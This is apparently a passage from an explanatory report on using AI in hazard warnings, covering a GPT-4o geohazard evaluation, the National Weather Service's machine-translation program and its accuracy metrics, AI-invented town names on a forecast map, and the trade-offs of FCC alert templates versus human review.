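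Suppose the river agency's English warning says to leave by the north road, but the translation says to take the south road. A translator would catch this by comparing the two texts. But if the forecaster had mistakenly typed "south" in the English version, the translation would match it, and only someone who knew that the south road floods first would catch the error. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a person who reads only the translation has no reason to think anything is missing.

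### A test of ChatGPT on geological hazards

In *Beyond structured knowledge*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, 60 questions about geological hazards such as landslides. They used the version released in May 2024 and collected the answers in February 2025. They asked each question in a new conversation, told the model to answer as an expert, and asked no follow-up questions.

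Eight specialists, from doctoral candidates to professors, graded the answers without consulting one another. They gave each answer a score from 0 to 1 on six qualities: knowledge, reasoning, accuracy, critical thinking, practical application and innovation. The table shows the average over all six.

| Type of question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 0.827 |
| How hazards form | 0.797 |
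| Differences between regions | 0.818 |
| Links between disciplines | 0.749 |
| Planning for a scenario | 0.673 |
| New research directions | 0.746 |

The paper's abstract gives an average of 0.591 for the last three types, but the scores in its results average 0.72. The drop from the first three types, which average 0.81, is therefore much smaller than the abstract suggests. Part of the drop comes from low marks for innovation, which averaged 0.55 overall and matters little to someone who needs a safe evacuation plan. The score of 0.58 for critical thinking is more concerning.

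The answers received an average accuracy grade of 0.83, which doesn't mean that 83% of their statements were correct. An answer can earn a good grade and still contain a dangerous mistake. When asked which type of slope is more likely to fail in an earthquake, GPT-4o's confident answer was slopes whose rock layers tilt into the hill. Engineers generally consider slopes more dangerous when the layers tilt the same way as the surface, because slabs of rock can slide along them. A town official might miss this error, which a geologist would notice at once.

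The specialists agreed well on the questions about how hazards form. On planning questions and those that linked disciplines, their agreement about which answers were better was close to chance. The answers may have been similar in quality, which would make them hard to rank. But if specialists do judge emergency plans so differently, approval by one of them is a weak check.

Wu and colleagues argue for human oversight because wrong answers can persuade non-experts and because the model's practical advice was often generic. These are good reasons to check its answers, but the researchers did not test whether a reviewer would catch the mistakes, and they included no human-written answers for comparison. They also removed stock disclaimers before grading, so the specialists didn't see some of the cautions an ordinary user would have seen.

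GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in 2025. A newer model may well get the slope question right. AI4Fire's test of 2026 models, described earlier, concerned smoke in camera images, so it gives little information about how well they answer written questions.

An agency could test the model it plans to use on the 60 published questions. It should also add new questions, because recent models may have been trained on the published ones. Some of the new questions should be about the agency's own area, such as which roads past landslides have blocked. Local engineers know this, but the model's training data may include very little about it.

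### How the National Weather Service translates warnings

About 26 million people in the United States have limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. National Weather Service (NWS) forecasters who spoke other languages used to translate by hand, on top of their normal duties. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI system that now does much of this work. The NWS developed the system with the translation company LILT.

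They first tried it for nine months in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where forecasters had translated weather bulletins for more than three decades. LILT's model was trained on hurricane bulletins the office had translated in 2017–2020. It drafted each new translation, a forecaster edited the draft, and a second reviewer approved each sentence. The system stored the approved sentences and reused them whenever the same English sentence recurred. Forecasters had an hour to review and edit the finished bulletin before the system sent it out.

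Translating a public hurricane advisory used to take 45 minutes to an hour. With the language model, it took 10–15 minutes in 2022 and 5–7 minutes in 2023. Over the same period, the share of the model's suggested words that matched the edited text rose from an estimated 65% before training to 95% and then 99%.

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign press release *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* calls these "accuracy scores above 95%". The scores measure agreement with editors who had the model's draft in front of them, and automation bias may have led those editors to accept some wording they would not have chosen themselves. The scores also come from Spanish hurricane bulletins, which repeat many of the same phrases. Even at 99%, an editor would have to change about four words in a 400-word advisory, and an error in one word,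 such as "not", could reverse the meaning of a warning.

For wider use, the NWS built a glossary that fixes the translation of particular terms. San Juan's forecasters had used "tronada" for "thunderstorm", but NWS staff with Cuban and Mexican backgrounds didn't recognise the word, so the glossary uses "tormenta" or "tormenta eléctrica". A glossary also prevents mistakes that general-purpose translators can make. Google Translate, for example, has turned "tornado watch" into the Spanish for "tornado clock", according to Truthdig's *If You Don’t Speak English, You Will No Longer Be Warned*.

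People still correct a selection of translations each month to keep the models up to date, but urgent warnings can go through a fully automatic route. LILT's accuracy score compares the model's words with a person's edits, so the published scores cover only translations that people check.

The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 24-13 Updated* (2026) covers experimental Spanish versions of several hurricane products. It acknowledges that the agency "does not review every product prior to issuance". Each translation carries a disclaimer that it may contain errors and omissions, and that the English text is the authorised version. The disclaimer protects the agency more than readers, who may need the translation because they can't read the English.

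By December 2025, about a quarter of the NWS's forecast offices were taking part in the project, along with the National Hurricane Center. The GAO found that the NWS had not documented measurable performance goals for it. MeriTalk reports that a new contract cut the project's funding by 40% and left the agency with limited ability to improve the models. Reviewers can do less about a recurring mistake if nobody can retrain the model.

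### Translating the translation back into English

To check its automatic translations, the NWS uses a second model to translate them back into English and software to compare the result with the original. Staff who don't speak the language can then look for differences in meaning. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that every translation goes through this comparison, and that the results show which products and languages need more training.

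An example in the 2025 paper shows that the scores can mislead. The model translated the title "Tropical Weather Outlook" into Spanish exactly as the human translators preferred, but its French version used the word for "forecast" where they had chosen one closer to "overview". Translated back into English, the Spanish became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and the French became "Tropical weather forecast". The table compares the two translations' scores with the levels that the NWS's advisers consider good or bad.

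| Measure | Spanish | French | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (matching words and phrases) | 6.6 | 0 | above 50 | below 15 |
| Fuzz (similarity of spelling) | 42 | 69 | above 70 | below 50 |
| chrF++ (matching groups of letters) | 29.6 | 38.7 | above 50 | below 30 |
| COMET (similarity of meaning) | 0.72 | 0.94 | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| TER (edits needed, as % of original words) | 200 | 33 | below 30 | above 70 |

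The Spanish scored worse than the French on four of the five measures, although it matched the human translation. The TER scores show why, since changing one word of the French back-translation restores the three-word English title, for a score of 1/3, or 33%, while the Spanish back-translation needs six edits, for a score of 200%. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose the phrase to illustrate the measures and note that its shortness artificially lowers some scores. But the NWS relies mainly on BLEU and COMET, and here both translations rate as bad on BLEU and good on COMET.

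Back-translation can also miss wording that conveys too little urgency. The NWS has used "aviso" for "warning", and a program could easily translate that back as "warning" without flagging a problem. *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (2022) surveyed 1,550 English speakers and 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States. The Spanish speakers consistently rated "aviso" as less urgent than many alternatives. They also rated it as less urgent than "advertencia", the official word for the milder "advisory". The study recommended "alerta" for "warning".

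Visitors to the NWS translation website can also rate a translation with a thumbs up or down, and reviewers correct those with negative ratings. The ratings may reveal awkward or confusing wording, but they are unlikely to reveal a missing instruction, since a reader would have to compare the translation with the English to notice it.

### Invented towns in Idaho

In January 2026, the NWS office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and lighter gusts at "Whata Bod", neither of which is a real town. The NWS confirmed that a local office had used generative AI to make the base map. The post stayed up from Saturday until Monday, the day the *Washington Post* asked about it.

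Anyone from the area could have spotted these names in seconds, and the forecast was fairly mild. A real town in the wrong place would have been harder to notice and potentially more harmful, because its residents might have believed the forecast. Town locations don't change between forecasts, so an office can prevent both kinds of error by reusing a map that a cartographer has already checked.

Some translation errors arise after an agency has published a message. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a correct Spanish message on Facebook. According to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, Facebook's automatic translator turned the Spanish term for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness" in English. A specialist who checked the Spanish before release would not have caught this error. The agency could reduce this risk by posting its own English text alongside the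 Spanish.

### Approved wording or a reader for every message

An agency can have specialists approve wording in advance or read each message before release. They can approve wording as a template, which fixes the whole message except for a few blanks, or as a glossary. A glossary is looser because the model still writes the sentences around the approved terms and can omit some of them.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, has adopted templates for phone alerts about 18 kinds of emergency. Its *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) requires participating companies to support the templates in English, 13 other written languages and American Sign Language from June 2028. Professional translators drafted the written versions, and the FCC then asked native speakers for comments. In response, it revised the templates in seven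 languages, partly to correct errors. Nobody commented on the Arabic, Portuguese or Italian versions, perhaps because they were good or perhaps because nobody had read them closely.

Advance approval also gives local officials a chance to object to an instruction. The city of Berkeley argued that the fire template conflicts with California's official terms. The template tells people to evacuate, but in California an "evacuation warning" means "prepare to evacuate". The FCC disagreed, because the state's definition also says that people who need extra time should leave immediately. It kept the template but let officials choose whether to use it. It also rejected general templates for evacuating or sheltering indoors, since a message that doesn't explain the danger could cause confusion or panic.

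The sender fills in the agency, place, time and any web link, and the phone shows these untranslated. This prevents a model from inventing a town, but it won't correct a place the sender typed wrongly. The table shows which errors each approach is likely to catch.

| Error | Glossary | Template | Specialist reads each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong term for a hazard | Usually prevents it | Prevents it | Usually catches it |
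| Missing instruction | Does not prevent it | Prevents it | Catches it if the reader compares both texts |
| Invented place name | Does not reliably prevent it | Prevents it in translation | Catches it if the reader compares both texts or knows the area |
| Wrong place in the English original | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Catches it only if the reader knows the situation |
| Approved term that sounds too mild | Repeats it | Repeats it | May miss it through habit |
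| Hazard with no approved wording | Offers little help | Cannot be used | Can check it |

A mistake in an approved term affects every message that uses it in the same way, so specialists should test the wording on the people who will receive it, as the researchers did with "aviso". Understanding the words may still not be enough. The Natural Hazards Center's *La voz de la experiencia* describes interviews with 25 Spanish speakers in the Tampa Bay area a year after Hurricane Milton. Many had felt unprepared despite efforts to provide more information in Spanish.

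Most of the work on templates comes at the start. The FCC's 18 templates in 13 languages amount to 234 texts. If translating and reviewing each text took four hours in total, the full set would take 936 hours, or about half a year for one person, plus time for occasional revisions. Phone companies also have to change their systems to display the templates.

Reading every message requires staff at all hours. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, so five languages would need 21 people, even if there were little to read on most nights. Offices could share a national team, but its members would know less about local roads and place names. Review would also delay each message, and a five-minute delay could use up half the notice in a tornado warning issued ten minutes ahead.

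Templates are therefore the better choice for the most urgent warnings, wherever one fits. Specialists can spend their time on longer bulletins and unusual hazards. Before release, software could also check in less than a second that the numbers, times and place names in the translation match the English. If they didn't, the system could send a template immediately and pass the full translation to a person.

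The NWS could estimate how often its unreviewed translations are seriously wrong by having bilingual forecasters check a random sample against the English. If they found no serious errors in 300 messages, the rate would probably be below 1%, by the same rule as for earthquake catalogues. The agency would need a separate sample for each language, because results for Spanish are no evidence of how accurate the Samoan translations are.
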